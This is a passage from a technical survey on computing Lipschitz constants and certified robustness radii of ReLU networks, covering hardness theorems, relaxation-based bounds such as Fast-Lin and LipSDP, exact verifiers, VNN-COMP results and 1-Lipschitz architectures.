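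The later version of the paper by Froese and colleagues closes this gap. They start from the formulas with k true variables and pack the numbers of those variables into one input as its digits. If there are ten variables and numbers 5 and 2 are true, the input is 52. The first hidden layer computes the leading digit as a sum of steep steps just below 10, 20 and so on up to 90. The network then subtracts 50, and the next layer computes the second digit in the same way. After k such layers, the digits are fed into the network for the formula. Inputs that aren't whole numbers can produce fractional digits, but the proof still works, because the formula's network has a positive output at some real input only if the formula has a solution with k true variables.

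A final ReLU makes the whole function zero if no solution exists. Approximating L within any ratio is therefore NP-hard with one input if the depth can grow. The same holds for r0. To show this, we leave out the final ReLU, lower the output slightly, and add a second decision boundary at x = R, as in the derivation with G.

Under the ETH, no algorithm for networks with one input runs in f(l) · N^o(l) steps. The k digits can also be spread over d inputs, with about k/d on each, and reading them then takes about k/d layers. The product of the number of inputs and the number of layers appears in the exponent because having more of one can make up for having fewer of the other.

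### Approximating the choice of pattern

If the network has one hidden layer but many inputs, the any-ratio theorems for L don't apply. Still, the only guarantee so far is the sum of slope changes, which can exceed L by a factor of 2n + 1. *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness* (Wang, Prakriya and Jha, 2022) gives constant-factor approximations for a different quantity, the formal global Lipschitz constant. This is the largest norm over all activation patterns, including those that no input produces.

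When ReLU i is on, it adds a vector a_i to the slope, namely its weight vector times its output weight. The formal constant is the largest dual norm of any sum of some of the a_i. For l-infinity inputs the dual norm is l1, and the l1 norm of a vector z is the largest value of Σ s_j z_j when every s_j is 1 or −1. The problem is therefore to choose the signs s_j and the on/off values σ_i so as to maximise

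Σ s_j σ_i a_ij,

where a_ij is coordinate j of a_i. Substituting σ_i = (1 + t_i)/2 turns the on/off values into signs as well. If another sign t_0 takes the place of the constant 1, every term is a number times a product of two signs.

The relaxation replaces each sign with a unit vector in many dimensions, and each product of signs with the inner product of the corresponding vectors. Signs are unit vectors on a line, so the relaxation cannot lower the maximum. The inner products form a matrix with ones on its diagonal and no negative eigenvalues, and the objective is linear in its entries. The relaxed problem is therefore a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem that algorithms can solve in polynomial time to any desired accuracy.

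By Grothendieck's inequality, a 1956 theorem from functional analysis, the relaxed maximum is at most K_G times the true one, where K_G is a constant whose exact value is unknown but is less than 1.783. For l2 inputs, the squared norm is a quadratic function of the signs, and a related inequality gives a factor of π/2 for the square, so the factor for the norm itself is √(π/2), or about 1.253.

The triangle network from the cut construction, which has L = √2, shows the loss. For this network, L² is the largest value of

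((t_1 − t_2)² + (t_2 − t_3)² + (t_1 − t_3)²) / 4

over three signs. Three unit vectors in a plane can do better by pointing 120 degrees apart. Each pair is then at squared distance 3, and the value is 9/4 instead of 2. The semidefinite program returns √(9/4) = 1.5 instead of 1.414, about 6% too much.

In general, the two factors are close to the best that an efficient algorithm can achieve. Wang and colleagues cite earlier proofs that beating √(π/2) is NP-hard, and that beating K_G is NP-hard under the unique games conjecture, an unproven assumption about a type of constraint problem. For lp inputs with p above 2, efficient algorithms can also achieve constant factors. For p strictly between 1 and 2, the formal constant is hard to approximate even within factors that grow almost as fast as a power of n. At p = 1 the problem is easy again, because the dual norm can be handled one coordinate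 at a time.

All these guarantees are relative to the formal constant, which can exceed L by an arbitrarily large factor when the output weights have both signs. If the output weights are all positive, the formal constant equals L, so the semidefinite program approximates L itself.

### Convex networks

A network with one hidden layer and positive output weights is the simplest kind of input convex network. Input convex networks have non-negative weights after the first layer, which makes the output a convex function of the input. Engineers use them in optimal control, among other fields, because a convex function is easy to minimise. Being easy to minimise does not make a function's Lipschitz constant L easy to compute, since L depends on where the function is steepest.

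Biases don't affect L in an input convex network, so one can set them to zero. The output f(x) is then the largest value of a · x over the network's slopes a. The dual norm of a slope a is the largest value of a · u over inputs u of norm at most 1. Taking both maxima together gives

L = the largest value of f on the unit ball.

The difficulty now depends on the shape of the ball, because a convex function on a shape with corners reaches its maximum at one of them. The l1 ball has 2d corners, which are the points with one coordinate equal to 1 or −1 and zeros elsewhere. Evaluating the network at these points gives L for l1 inputs. With one hidden layer, this means summing the positive and negative entries of the a_i separately for each coordinate and taking the largest absolute value among all the sums.

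The l-infinity ball has 2^d corners, one for each way of setting every coordinate to 1 or −1. Checking them all is feasible for 10 inputs, which give 1,024 corners, but not for 784. Computing L for l-infinity inputs is therefore fixed-parameter tractable in d, although it is NP-hard when d can grow. Froese and colleagues prove both running times for input convex networks of any depth, using linear programs in place of evaluations.

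The earlier example with weight vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1) computes

f(x) = max(0, x_1) + max(0, x_2) + max(0, x_2 − x_1).

At the corners of the l1 ball, f(1, 0) = 1, f(−1, 0) = 1, f(0, 1) = 2 and f(0, −1) = 0, so L is 2 for l1 inputs. Among the corners of the square, f is largest at (−1, 1), where it equals 3, so L is 3 for l-infinity inputs. Checking every subset of the ReLUs gave the same two values earlier.

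For p strictly between 1 and infinity, the lp ball is round and has no finite list of corners. Whether computing L was still fixed-parameter tractable remained open until 2026, when several groups independently proved it W[1]-hard. The spikes of the clique network don't work here because each needs a negative weight in the middle, so the proofs required a new way to encode nodes.

Das and colleagues give each of the k colours its own plane, so d = 2k. In each plane they place one point on the unit circle for every node of that colour, together with its mirror image through the centre. These points are the corners of a polygon, which touches the circle only there. The polygon is a zonotope generated by the vectors along half of its edges. Combining all k polygons gives a zonotope whose farthest points from the origin each correspond to one corner in every plane, and so to one node of each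 colour.

At this stage every choice of nodes gives a slope of the same length. For each pair of colours, Das and colleagues therefore add very short vectors, which lengthen the slope slightly more if the two chosen nodes share an edge. A linear program can always find suitable vectors because the points that encode pairs of nodes all have the same length, which leaves room to raise or lower the gain at each point slightly. L then reaches a certain threshold exactly when the k nodes exist.

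They move from l2 to other norms with a short calculation. For small ε,

|1 + εx|^p + |1 − εx|^p ≈ 2 + p(p − 1)ε²x².

If the slope contains each number x of the l2 construction twice, as 1 + εx and as 1 − εx, then the p-th power of the slope's lp norm measures the squared l2 norm, up to a known shift and scale. This proves W[1]-hardness for every rational p with 1 < p < ∞. Under the ETH, it also rules out running times of f(d) · N^o(d), so listing the corners of the zonotope is again nearly optimal.

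*Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana, 2026) proves the l2 result differently, using networks with 11k + 1 inputs. These networks have whole-number weights and at most nine nonzero input weights per hidden unit, so the problem remains hard for sparse networks. Das and colleagues mention another l2 proof that an agentic AI pipeline produced.

### How accuracy and dimension trade off

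W[1]-hardness does not apply to approximating L to a constant accuracy. L is the largest value of f on the unit ball, so one can approximate it by evaluating f at a finite set of points such that every point of the ball is within ε of one of them. f changes by at most Lε over that distance, so the largest of these values is at least (1 − ε)L. About (1 + 2/ε)^d points are enough. For a 10% error, this is 9,261 points with three inputs and about 1.7 × 10^13 with ten.

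The number of points doesn't depend on the number of ReLUs, and the argument works in every norm. Froese and colleagues cite a randomised algorithm by Vladimir Shenmaier that has a similar running time and succeeds with probability 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. Their own randomised method first shrinks the network by replacing the vectors a_i with about d log d / ε² others, which with high probability changes the zonotope's size by a factor of at most 1 + ε. It then lists the corners of the resulting zonotope. Froese and colleagues expect this method to be slower in the worst case but possibly faster in practice.

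Das and colleagues report that a deterministic algorithm by Cao and colleagues takes f(d) · ε^(−(d−1)/2) steps times a polynomial in the input size and log(1/ε), where d is the number of inputs and ε is the allowed error. With 11 inputs, the exponent of 1/ε is 5, so reducing the error from 10% to 1% multiplies the running time by about 100,000.

This dependence on accuracy is largely unavoidable. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana prove that, unless all W[1] problems are fixed-parameter tractable, no deterministic algorithm approximates L within 1 + ε for l2 inputs in time g(d) times a polynomial in the input size and 1/ε. In their construction, the values of L with and without a solution differ by a fraction of at least one over a polynomial in the input size. Running such an algorithm with ε below this fraction would therefore solve a W[1]-hard problem in time g(d) times a polynomial in the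 input size. Under the ETH, Cao and colleagues also rule out a dependence of (1/ε)^o(d).

### The radius of a convex classifier

For a classifier with two classes and one convex output f, the difficulty of finding r0 depends on which side of the boundary the input lies on. When f is positive at the input, r0 is the distance to the nearest point where f ≤ 0. Those points form a convex set, so the nearest one can be found in polynomial time in the l1, l2 and l-infinity norms. The same computation finds the best attack and proves that no closer one exists.

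If f is negative at the input, r0 is the radius at which the largest value of f on the ball reaches zero. As with L, one needs to check only the 2d corners of the ball under l1 and the 2^d corners under l-infinity. Computing r0 under l2 is W[1]-hard because, when f has no biases, the classifier f − 1 has r0 = 1/L at the origin.

With more than two classes, making every score convex doesn't preserve these advantages. A margin is the difference of two scores, and the difference of two convex functions is generally not convex. The margin's output weights include both positive and negative values, so the hardness results for general networks apply.

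In the table, n is the number of ReLUs in a network with one hidden layer, and ε is a constant.

| Network class | Norm on inputs | Exact L | Approximate L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any, with d and l constant | l1, l2, l-infinity | Polynomial time | Not needed |
| One input, any depth | Any lp | NP-hard | NP-hard within any ratio |
| Three or more layers, any d | Any lp | NP-hard | NP-hard within any ratio, and W[1]-hard in d |
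| One hidden layer, output weights of both signs | Any lp with p ≥ 1 | NP-hard, and W[1]-hard in d | Within 2n + 1; constant factors only for the formal constant |
| Input convex, any depth | l1 | Polynomial time | Not needed |
| Input convex, any depth | l-infinity | NP-hard, but FPT in d | Within 1.783 for one hidden layer |
| Input convex, one hidden layer | l2 | NP-hard, and W[1]-hard in d | Within 1.253; within 1 + ε in FPT time |
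| Input convex, one hidden layer | lp with 2 < p < ∞ | W[1]-hard in d for rational p | Within a constant; within 1 + ε in FPT time |
| Input convex, one hidden layer | lp with 1 < p < 2 | W[1]-hard in d for rational p | No constant factor for large d; within 1 + ε in FPT time |

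## How certified bounds are computed and how far they fall from the true values

The hardness theorems rule out an efficient algorithm that is accurate on every network, but they do not rule out one whose bounds are always valid and sometimes loose. Practical methods for bounding r0 and L are of this second kind. Each gains speed by ignoring some fact about the network, such as which ReLUs can be active together, and gives loose bounds on networks where that fact matters.

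### Two lines for an undecided ReLU

Suppose the argument y of a ReLU stays between l and u for all inputs in a ball. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU is always on and its output is y. If u ≤ 0, it is always off and its output is 0. Both cases are linear and cause no error. The difficulty comes from the undecided ReLUs, those with l < 0 < u. Fast-Lin, an algorithm that Weng and colleagues introduced in 2018, encloses each of them between two parallel lines:

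u/(u − l) · y ≤ max(0, y) ≤ u/(u − l) · (y − l).

For example, if y lies between −1 and 3, the lines are 0.75y and 0.75(y + 1). At y = 0, the ReLU outputs 0, and the lines equal 0 and 0.75.

To bound a margin from below, Fast-Lin uses the lower line for every undecided ReLU with a positive output weight and the upper line for every one with a negative output weight. This gives a linear function that never exceeds the margin on the ball. The minimum of a linear function over a ball of radius ε is its value at the centre minus ε times the dual norm of its slope, so this step needs no optimisation software. In a deeper network, the algorithm first treats each hidden neuron as an output and computes its l and u in the same way, layer by layer. Since l and u depend on ε, it repeats the calculation for different values of ε and keeps the largest one at which the bound on the margin is positive.

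Take the network

g(x) = 1 − max(0, x_1 + x_2) − max(0, x_1 − x_2)

at the origin, with an l-infinity ball of radius ε. Both arguments lie between −2ε and 2ε, so both upper lines are (y + 2ε)/2. Substituting them gives

g(x) ≥ 1 − (x_1 + x_2 + 2ε)/2 − (x_1 − x_2 + 2ε)/2 = 1 − x_1 − 2ε ≥ 1 − 3ε.

This certifies a radius of 1/3, but the true radius is 1/2. The two ReLUs together subtract 2x_1 if both are on and x_1 + x_2 or x_1 − x_2 if only one is, so they never subtract more than 2ε. The gap comes from the upper lines, which each give 1.5ε at the input (ε, 0), where each ReLU outputs only ε. The product bound on L is 2 · 2 = 4, which certifies a radius of only 1/4.

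Fast-Lin's successors in the CROWN family keep the upper line but choose the lower one more freely. The line αy lies below max(0, y) for every α between 0 and 1, and the best α depends on the rest of the network. The verifier α,β-CROWN tunes such bounds by gradient ascent on a graphics processor, for the hidden layers and the output at the same time (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Any α in this range gives a valid bound, so the tuning can stop at any time.

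### Bounding the gradient

Fast-Lip, from the same 2018 paper, instead bounds the local Lipschitz constant and divides the margin by that bound. It starts from the same three groups of ReLUs. In a 2-layer network, the always-on ReLUs contribute a fixed amount to each coordinate of the gradient, and each undecided ReLU may or may not contribute. The coordinate is largest when only the positive undecided contributions are included, and smallest when only the negative ones are. Fast-Lip takes the larger absolute value of these two extremes for each coordinate, then the dual norm of the resulting vector. For deeper networks, it carries such intervals through the product of weight matrices layer by layer.

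In the example, the two ReLUs contribute (−1, −1) and (−1, 1) to the gradient when they are on. The first coordinate is therefore between −2 and 0, and the second is between −1 and 1. Their largest absolute values are 2 and 1, which gives an l1 norm of 3 and again a certified radius of 1/3. The true L is 2. Fast-Lip's bound is larger because it lets each coordinate use its own activation pattern, even though the first coordinate reaches −2 only if both ReLUs are on and the second reaches 1 or −1 only if one of them is off.

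If a ball is so small that no ReLU is undecided, the gradient is constant and the method is exact. As the ball grows, more ReLUs become undecided and the intervals widen. In deep networks they can become so wide that the global product bound is tighter. On a 6-layer classifier of small colour photographs, Weng and colleagues certified an average l2 radius of 0.041 with Fast-Lin, 0.011 with the product bound and 0.003 with Fast-Lip.

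CLEVER and SeqLip estimate L without a guarantee. CLEVER's estimate can be too low because it relies on sampled gradients. SeqLip must solve a hard maximisation for each hidden layer. On all but small layers it uses a pattern that may not give the maximum, so the product of the results need not be an upper bound.

### Semidefinite bounds

LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues published in 2019, compares two inputs instead of examining one ball. If the argument of a ReLU changes by Δ between the two inputs, its output changes by some amount a between 0 and Δ, and therefore

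a(Δ − a) ≥ 0.

*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives the general form of this inequality, for activation functions whose slope stays between any two fixed numbers. LipSDP combines the inequalities for all the ReLUs into a bound on how much the output can change.

The network 1 − |x| shows how. Let the input change by d, and let the outputs of max(0, x) and max(0, −x) change by a and b. The network's output changes by −(a + b), and multiplying out confirms that

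d² − (a + b)² = (d − a + b)² + 2a(d − a) + 2b(−d − b).

The first term on the right is a square, and the other two are nonnegative by the inequality for each ReLU. So (a + b)² ≤ d², which proves that L ≤ 1. The true value for this network is 1, while the product bound is 2.

In this identity, each ReLU's inequality has a multiplier of 2. LipSDP searches over one multiplier per ReLU to find the smallest L² for which the remainder is never negative. A quadratic expression is never negative if its matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so this search is a semidefinite program. The Grothendieck-based program for one hidden layer uses a different relaxation, which replaces the on/off choices with vectors. LipSDP applies at any depth, but only to the l2 norm.

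LipSDP is slow on deep networks because its matrix grows with depth. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) describes two faster successors. ECLipsE solves a series of small semidefinite programs, and in tests its bounds are nearly as close to the true constant as LipSDP's. EP-LipSDP reformulates LipSDP as an eigenvalue problem with the same optimal bound. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) extends ECLipsE's layer-by-layer approach to local constants, with a separate range of slopes for each neuron.

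All the global versions, however fast, ignore the network's biases, because biases cancel when one subtracts the values at two inputs. The sum of k copies of the earlier example max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1) has L = k, but without its biases it is zero everywhere, so L = 0. Both networks have the same weights, so LipSDP returns the same bound for both, and that bound must be at least k to be valid for the first. Its relative error for the network without biases is therefore infinite.

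Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, prove that such networks exist for ReLU and tanh activations, with a true constant that ranges from zero to something proportional to the width as only the biases change. They conclude that the looseness can be proportional to the width in each layer and so grow exponentially with depth. A second hidden layer brings a related problem. The function

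max(0, −1000 · max(0, 1000x))

is zero everywhere, because the outer ReLU never turns on. With a bias of 1 inside the outer ReLU, the function has a slope of −1,000,000 just to the right of x = 0. A method that ignores biases must therefore return at least a million for both.

None of this follows from NP-hardness. For one hidden layer, the polynomial-time bound that adds up changes in slope is zero for the sum without biases, and it is always within a factor of 2n + 1 of the true value. LipSDP has no such guarantee for the same class of networks, although it is often much tighter in practice.

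Rescaling a network's hidden units can easily achieve part of LipSDP's advantage over the product bound. Multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the function unchanged but can change the product bound. For a 3-layer network of width 100 trained on the MNIST handwritten digits, Kuang and colleagues obtained a product bound of 26.78. Optimising the scaling lowered it to 21.94 in 31 seconds, while ECLipsE reached 17.88 in 4 minutes and 46 seconds. Rescaling alone therefore achieved 54% of ECLipsE's reduction. All three numbers are upper bounds, so the comparison does not show how far 17.88 lies above the true L.

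### Exact search

An exact method has to settle every undecided ReLU. The usual way is to give each of them a variable s that must be 0 or 1, and to tie its output z to its argument y by four linear inequalities:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ y, z ≤ us, z ≤ y − l(1 − s).

The linear constraints force z = y when s = 1 and z = 0 when s = 0. A problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers is a mixed-integer program, and mature commercial software exists for solving such programs. LipMIP, which Jordan and Dimakis published with their hardness theorem, writes both the forward pass and the gradient calculation in this form. The program's optimum is the exact local Lipschitz constant for l1 or l-infinity inputs, provided the network is not one of the exceptional ones for which the chain rule gives wrong gradients.

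If s may take any value between 0 and 1, the last two inequalities together allow z to be as large as u(y − l)/(u − l), which is Fast-Lin's upper line. The relaxed problem is a linear program, and LipLP, the relaxed version of LipMIP, solves only this program. The exact solver then uses branch and bound. It fixes one s at 0 and at 1, solves the relaxed problem for each case, and keeps splitting the cases that could still contain the maximum. The largest relaxed value among the open cases is always an upper bound on L, so one can stop the solver early and still use that bound in a certificate. In the worst case, the number of cases doubles with every ReLU.

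Newer exact methods follow the same idea. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana list LipBaB (2021), ExLipBaB (2026) and a formulation with quadratic constraints by Couëllan, Jan and Sbihi (2026). Biertümpfel, Hu and Seiler combine semidefinite bounds with an exponential-time search. Kuang and colleagues describe this combination as a way to reduce the errors from ignoring biases.

Given enough time, a complete verifier uses exact search to either prove that no input in a given ball changes the decision or find one that does. Running it on balls of different sizes finds the robustness radius r0. If time runs out, the largest ball already proved safe still gives a valid certified radius. Reluplex, a 2017 verifier, split ReLUs one at a time and could take hours to check one input to a network with 5 input variables and 300 hidden neurons.

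Modern verifiers combine splitting with the fast line bounds. The β in α,β-CROWN refers to a method that adds the constraint from each split, such as y ≥ 0, to the bound propagation, which avoids solving a linear program for every case. The tool also adds cutting planes, which are inequalities that every true solution satisfies but some solutions of the relaxed problem violate. For smaller networks, it can pass the problem to a mixed-integer solver.

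### What better lines cannot fix

Fast-Lin's upper line is the tightest upper bound possible for a convex relaxation that treats neurons one at a time. The line joins the points (l, 0) and (u, u), which both lie on the ReLU's graph, and any convex set that contains the graph must also contain the segment between them.

The three-vertex network from the section on deeper networks shows how much this can cost. The function

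f(x) = |x_1 − x_2| − |x_1 − x_3| − |x_2 − x_3|

is never positive, by the triangle inequality. The classifier f(x) − 1 gives the same decision everywhere, so its robustness radius at the origin is infinite. Now relax the ReLUs on the l-infinity ball of radius ε. Each absolute value consists of two ReLUs, max(0, y) and max(0, −y), with y between −2ε and 2ε. Their upper lines add up to 2ε for every y. At the origin the relaxation therefore allows |x_1 − x_2| to be 2ε. It also has to allow 0, the true value, for the two other terms, whatever lower lines one chooses. The bound on f is then at least 2ε, and no method of this type certifies a radius above 1/2.

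Splitting on the sign of x_1 − x_2 removes the error, but only with the right lower lines. Suppose x_1 ≥ x_2. The first term is now exactly x_1 − x_2. Fast-Lin's fixed lines give a lower bound of zero for the two other terms, so the bound on f remains 2ε. With freely chosen lines, one can use |x_1 − x_3| ≥ x_1 − x_3 and |x_2 − x_3| ≥ x_3 − x_2, and then

f(x) ≤ (x_1 − x_2) − (x_1 − x_3) − (x_3 − x_2) = 0.

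The case x_1 ≤ x_2 is symmetric. Two cases and a good choice of α prove robustness at every distance.

Salman and colleagues named this limit the convex relaxation barrier in 2019. They solved the best single-neuron relaxation exactly on a range of image classifiers and found that it did little to close the gap between certificates and attacks. Baader and colleagues proved in 2024 that rewriting the network does not always help, because for some simple functions of several inputs, the best single-neuron relaxation is inexact for every ReLU network that computes the function.

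One can also relax several neurons together. For f, the tightest convex set around the joint behaviour of all six ReLUs gives the exact maximum of 0. But on a larger graph, the same construction would determine whether some cut has positive weight, which is an NP-complete problem. No efficient algorithm can therefore optimise over the joint set for every graph unless P = NP. In 2026, Mao and colleagues showed that in deeper networks, even relaxations of many neurons at once can remain inexact unless one splits the inputs or adds neurons to the network.

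A relaxation barrier applies only to methods that relax the neurons in a particular way, but it holds without assumptions such as P ≠ NP, and unlimited computing time would not remove it. The function f, which has three inputs, is easy for other methods. The hardness theorems depend on P ≠ NP and apply to every efficient algorithm. They imply that each such algorithm fails on some networks, which may be large and unusual.

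### Gaps measured in 2018 and 2020

Measuring how loose a bound is requires the true value, so the comparison is limited to small networks. Weng and colleagues used Reluplex to compute exact l-infinity radii for two networks that classify digits, each with 20 neurons per layer. For larger networks, they could only compare certificates with attacks. The table extends the comparison given earlier for the smallest network, again with averages over 100 images. CIFAR images are small colour photographs.

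| Network | Product bound | Fast-Lin | Exact radius | Best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 20 | – | 0.0309 | 0.0777 | 0.0806 |
| MNIST, 3 layers of 20 | – | 0.0229 | 0.0682 | 0.0811 |
| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024 | 0.0026 | 0.0308 | – | 0.1291 |
| MNIST, 3 layers of 1,024 | 0.0001 | 0.0222 | – | 0.1484 |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 | below 0.0001 | 0.0082 | – | 0.1303 |
| CIFAR, 5 layers of 2,048 | below 0.0001 | 0.0017 | – | 0.0235 |
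| CIFAR, 6 layers of 2,048 | below 0.0001 | 0.0009 | – | 0.0187 |

On the two small networks, the exact radius is 2.5 and 3.0 times the certified one. The most thorough linear-programming method in the comparison raised the certified radius only to 0.0319 and 0.0246, closing 2% and 4% of the gap to the exact value, as one would expect from the relaxation barrier. Under l2, where Weng and colleagues have no exact values, the same method gave a larger improvement over Fast-Lin, from 0.63 to 0.92 on the 2-layer network.

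On the larger digit classifiers, the ratio of attack distance to certified bound rises from about 4 with two layers to 16 with four, because the bounds shrink to about a quarter of their size while the attack distances hardly change. On the small networks, the attack distances were within 4% and 19% of the exact radius, so most of the widening gap probably comes from loose bounds, although the data cannot prove this. Fast-Lin took 0.1 to 61 seconds per image on one processor core for the networks with 1,024 or more neurons per layer, in all norms.

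Jordan and Dimakis used LipMIP in 2020 to measure the errors of Lipschitz estimates directly. They computed local constants on l-infinity balls of radius 0.1 for networks with three hidden layers of 20 ReLUs that distinguished the digits 1 and 7. They also computed constants over the whole unit cube for networks with ten inputs and 70 hidden ReLUs, trained on synthetic data. A positive error means the estimate was above the exact L.

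| Method | Guarantee | Error on digits 1 and 7 | Error on synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steepest sampled gradient | Lower bound | −42% | −33% |
| CLEVER | None | −37% | +28% |
| LipLP | Upper bound | +39% | +362% |
| Fast-Lip | Upper bound | +63% | +388% |
| LipSDP | Upper bound | +114% | +39% |
| SeqLip | None | +120% | +99% |
| Product bound | Upper bound | +213% | +997% |

An estimate that is 213% too high is 3.13 times L, so the certified radius is about a third of what the exact constant would give. CLEVER's estimate on the digits is 37% too low, so dividing the margin by it gives a radius 59% larger than the exact quotient, which is not guaranteed to be below r0.

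LipLP and Fast-Lip give the best upper bounds on the digits but are far worse than LipSDP on the synthetic data. The regions probably explain much of this. Many ReLUs are fixed as active or inactive within a small ball, which helps the local methods, but few are on the whole cube. LipSDP ignores the region. It also bounds the l2 constant, and converting that to l-infinity inputs can loosen the bound by a factor of up to the square root of the number of inputs, which is 28 for the digits and about 3 for the synthetic data.

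LipMIP took 69 seconds on average for the digits and 39 seconds for the synthetic data, with large variation between networks, while Fast-Lip took about a thousandth of a second. The absolute errors of the other methods grew during training, so a comparison on untrained networks would have understated their errors. Bounds can be much looser in deeper and wider networks than in these small ones. Kuang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the product bound was too large by a factor of about 100 in one case and more than 10²⁰ in another.

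### Verifiers in 2026

These measurements are several years old, and complete verifiers now run on much larger networks. The main public comparison is VNN-COMP, an annual competition whose organisers run all tools on rented hardware of equal cost. The 2025 competition had 8 teams and 25 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026, Ladner and colleagues ranked 13 tools on 30 benchmarks with 3,618 verification problems. α,β-CROWN came first, Vibecheck second, and PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, third. Vibecheck's developers created it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

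The networks in 2026 ranged from about 100 parameters, in a benchmark designed to test the verifiers themselves, to 138 million in VGGNet16, which classifies large photographs. Most image classifiers were in between. Two residual networks for CIFAR-100 photographs, for example, had 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters, and a verifier had 100 seconds per image.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. One benchmark contains networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and a verifier can split a two-dimensional input region into small pieces. PyRAT splits the inputs on smaller problems and the ReLUs on larger networks. Some VGGNet16 problems allow changes to only one pixel, while others allow changes to all 150,528 input values. The two small vision transformers in the competition have fewer than 80,000 parameters, but they have 3,072 inputs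 and activations that are harder to bound than ReLUs. Their problems allow each pixel to change by at most 1/255 of its range.

A verifier earns 10 points for a correct answer, nothing for running out of time and −150 points for a wrong answer, so leaving a problem unsolved is better than answering it wrongly. The score does not measure how close a certified radius comes to r0, because each problem fixes the size of the ball in advance. The proposers also select the problems. For CIFAR-100 and the vision transformers, they removed images that the basic CROWN bounds could verify, and for the transformers they also removed images on which a strong attack succeeded. The share of problems that a tool solves is therefore a poor guide to how it would do on ordinary test images.

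Even with exact search, the answer depends on the arithmetic, because verifiers usually assume real-number arithmetic while networks compute with rounded numbers. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the constraints, so a proof of robustness and a counterexample could in principle both count as correct. Since 2026, the organisers have required the input to lie exactly within the stated region. They evaluate it with one fixed version of the software, and an output that misses the condition by at most 10⁻⁴ no longer counts against a tool that claims to have proved robustness.

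## Networks built so that their bounds are easy to compute

The hardness theorems concern algorithms that must handle every ReLU network. A designer needs a bound for only one network, and can choose a network for which an easy-to-compute bound is nearly tight.

The theorems don't prevent such a network from being robust. Huster and colleagues describe a robust classifier with a simple certificate for two classes whose training images are more than c apart. Its score is 1 at each image of the first class and −1 at each image of the second, and it moves linearly to zero over a distance of c/2 from each image. The function therefore has L = 2/c, and margin / L certifies a radius of c/2 at every training image. For 95% of the images in CIFAR-10, the nearest image of another class is at least 4.58 away in the l2 norm, with pixel values between 0 and 1, so this construction could certify a radius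 of 2.29 for them. But it would be useless on new images, because the score is zero at any input more than c/2 from every training image. It is difficult to find a network that has large certified radii and also generalises.

### Layers that never stretch distances

A function is 1-Lipschitz if its Lipschitz constant is at most 1. Under l2, a ReLU network is 1-Lipschitz if each of its weight matrices has an operator norm of at most 1, because the product bound is then at most 1.

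This constraint alone doesn't make r0 easier to compute or improve the certificate. Dividing each weight matrix by its operator norm, and scaling the biases to match, gives any ReLU network a product bound of 1. This divides all scores by the same factor, so the network's decisions and r0 don't change. Computing r0 for 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks is therefore as hard as for ReLU networks in general. The certificate doesn't change either, because the margin and the product bound are divided by the same factor.

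The constraint helps only if it applies during training. An ordinary network can reduce its training loss by multiplying all its scores by a constant, which increases L by the same factor and leaves the certificate unchanged. A 1-Lipschitz network can't do this, so it has to move the decision boundary away from the training images to increase its margins.

The network's layers also should not shrink distances too much. Ten layers whose matrices have singular values 1 and 1/2 can shrink a change by a factor of 1,024, but the certificate is still computed as if the change kept its full size. An orthogonal matrix, whose singular values are all 1, preserves the length of every change. With two classes, if the score falls at a rate of exactly 1 on the way to the nearest boundary, the certified radius equals r0. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, call networks with this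 property signed distance classifiers.

ReLUs make the property hard to achieve. Suppose a ReLU network with one input has layers of norm at most 1 and a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere, as |x| does. Then no layer may shorten a change in the input, but a ReLU layer does so whenever a unit that responds to the change is off. Every responding unit must therefore be on at almost every input, which makes the first hidden layer affine. The same argument applies to each later layer, so the whole network is affine and cannot compute |x|. Anil, Lucas and Grosse proved this in 2019, a year after Huster and colleagues proved a similar limitation for l-infinity.

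Sorting activations solve the problem. The simplest, MinMax, groups units into pairs and replaces each pair (a, b) with (max(a, b), min(a, b)). Since it only reorders numbers, it preserves the length of small changes to its input. To compute |x|, the first layer maps x to (x/√2, −x/√2), and MinMax turns this into (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2). The output layer then takes a weighted sum with weights 1/√2 and −1/√2, which gives |x|. Both weight vectors have length 1, so the product bound is 1. With the same construction, the product bound certifies the full radius of 1 for the classifier 1 − |x|, compared with only 1/2 for the ReLU version.

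MinMax does not compute anything that ReLUs cannot, since a ReLU network can build the maximum and minimum of two numbers. The bound improves because it treats the pair as one unit. One can also keep the ReLUs and bound a larger block jointly. For example, the residual layer

x − 2 max(0, x) = −|x|

adds the input back to the output of a ReLU. Bounding its two terms separately gives 1 + 2 = 3, but the layer as a whole is 1-Lipschitz. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Murari and colleagues that networks of 1-Lipschitz residual layers with ReLUs can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with one output on a bounded set. For several outputs, they know of no such result.

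### Keeping the matrices orthogonal

An ordinary training step makes an orthogonal weight matrix W lose its orthogonality. One remedy is to penalize the difference between WᵀW and the identity matrix, but this leaves W only nearly orthogonal. Another is to train an unconstrained matrix θ and set W = exp(θ − θᵀ), which is orthogonal for every θ. In two dimensions, θ − θᵀ has zeros on the diagonal and t and −t off the diagonal, and its exponential is a rotation by the angle t.

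*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) updates the orthogonal matrices directly. Each training step multiplies the current matrix by a rotation small enough that a few terms of the exponential series approximate it well. Once per pass through the data, the algorithm replaces the matrix with the nearest orthogonal one to remove accumulated errors.

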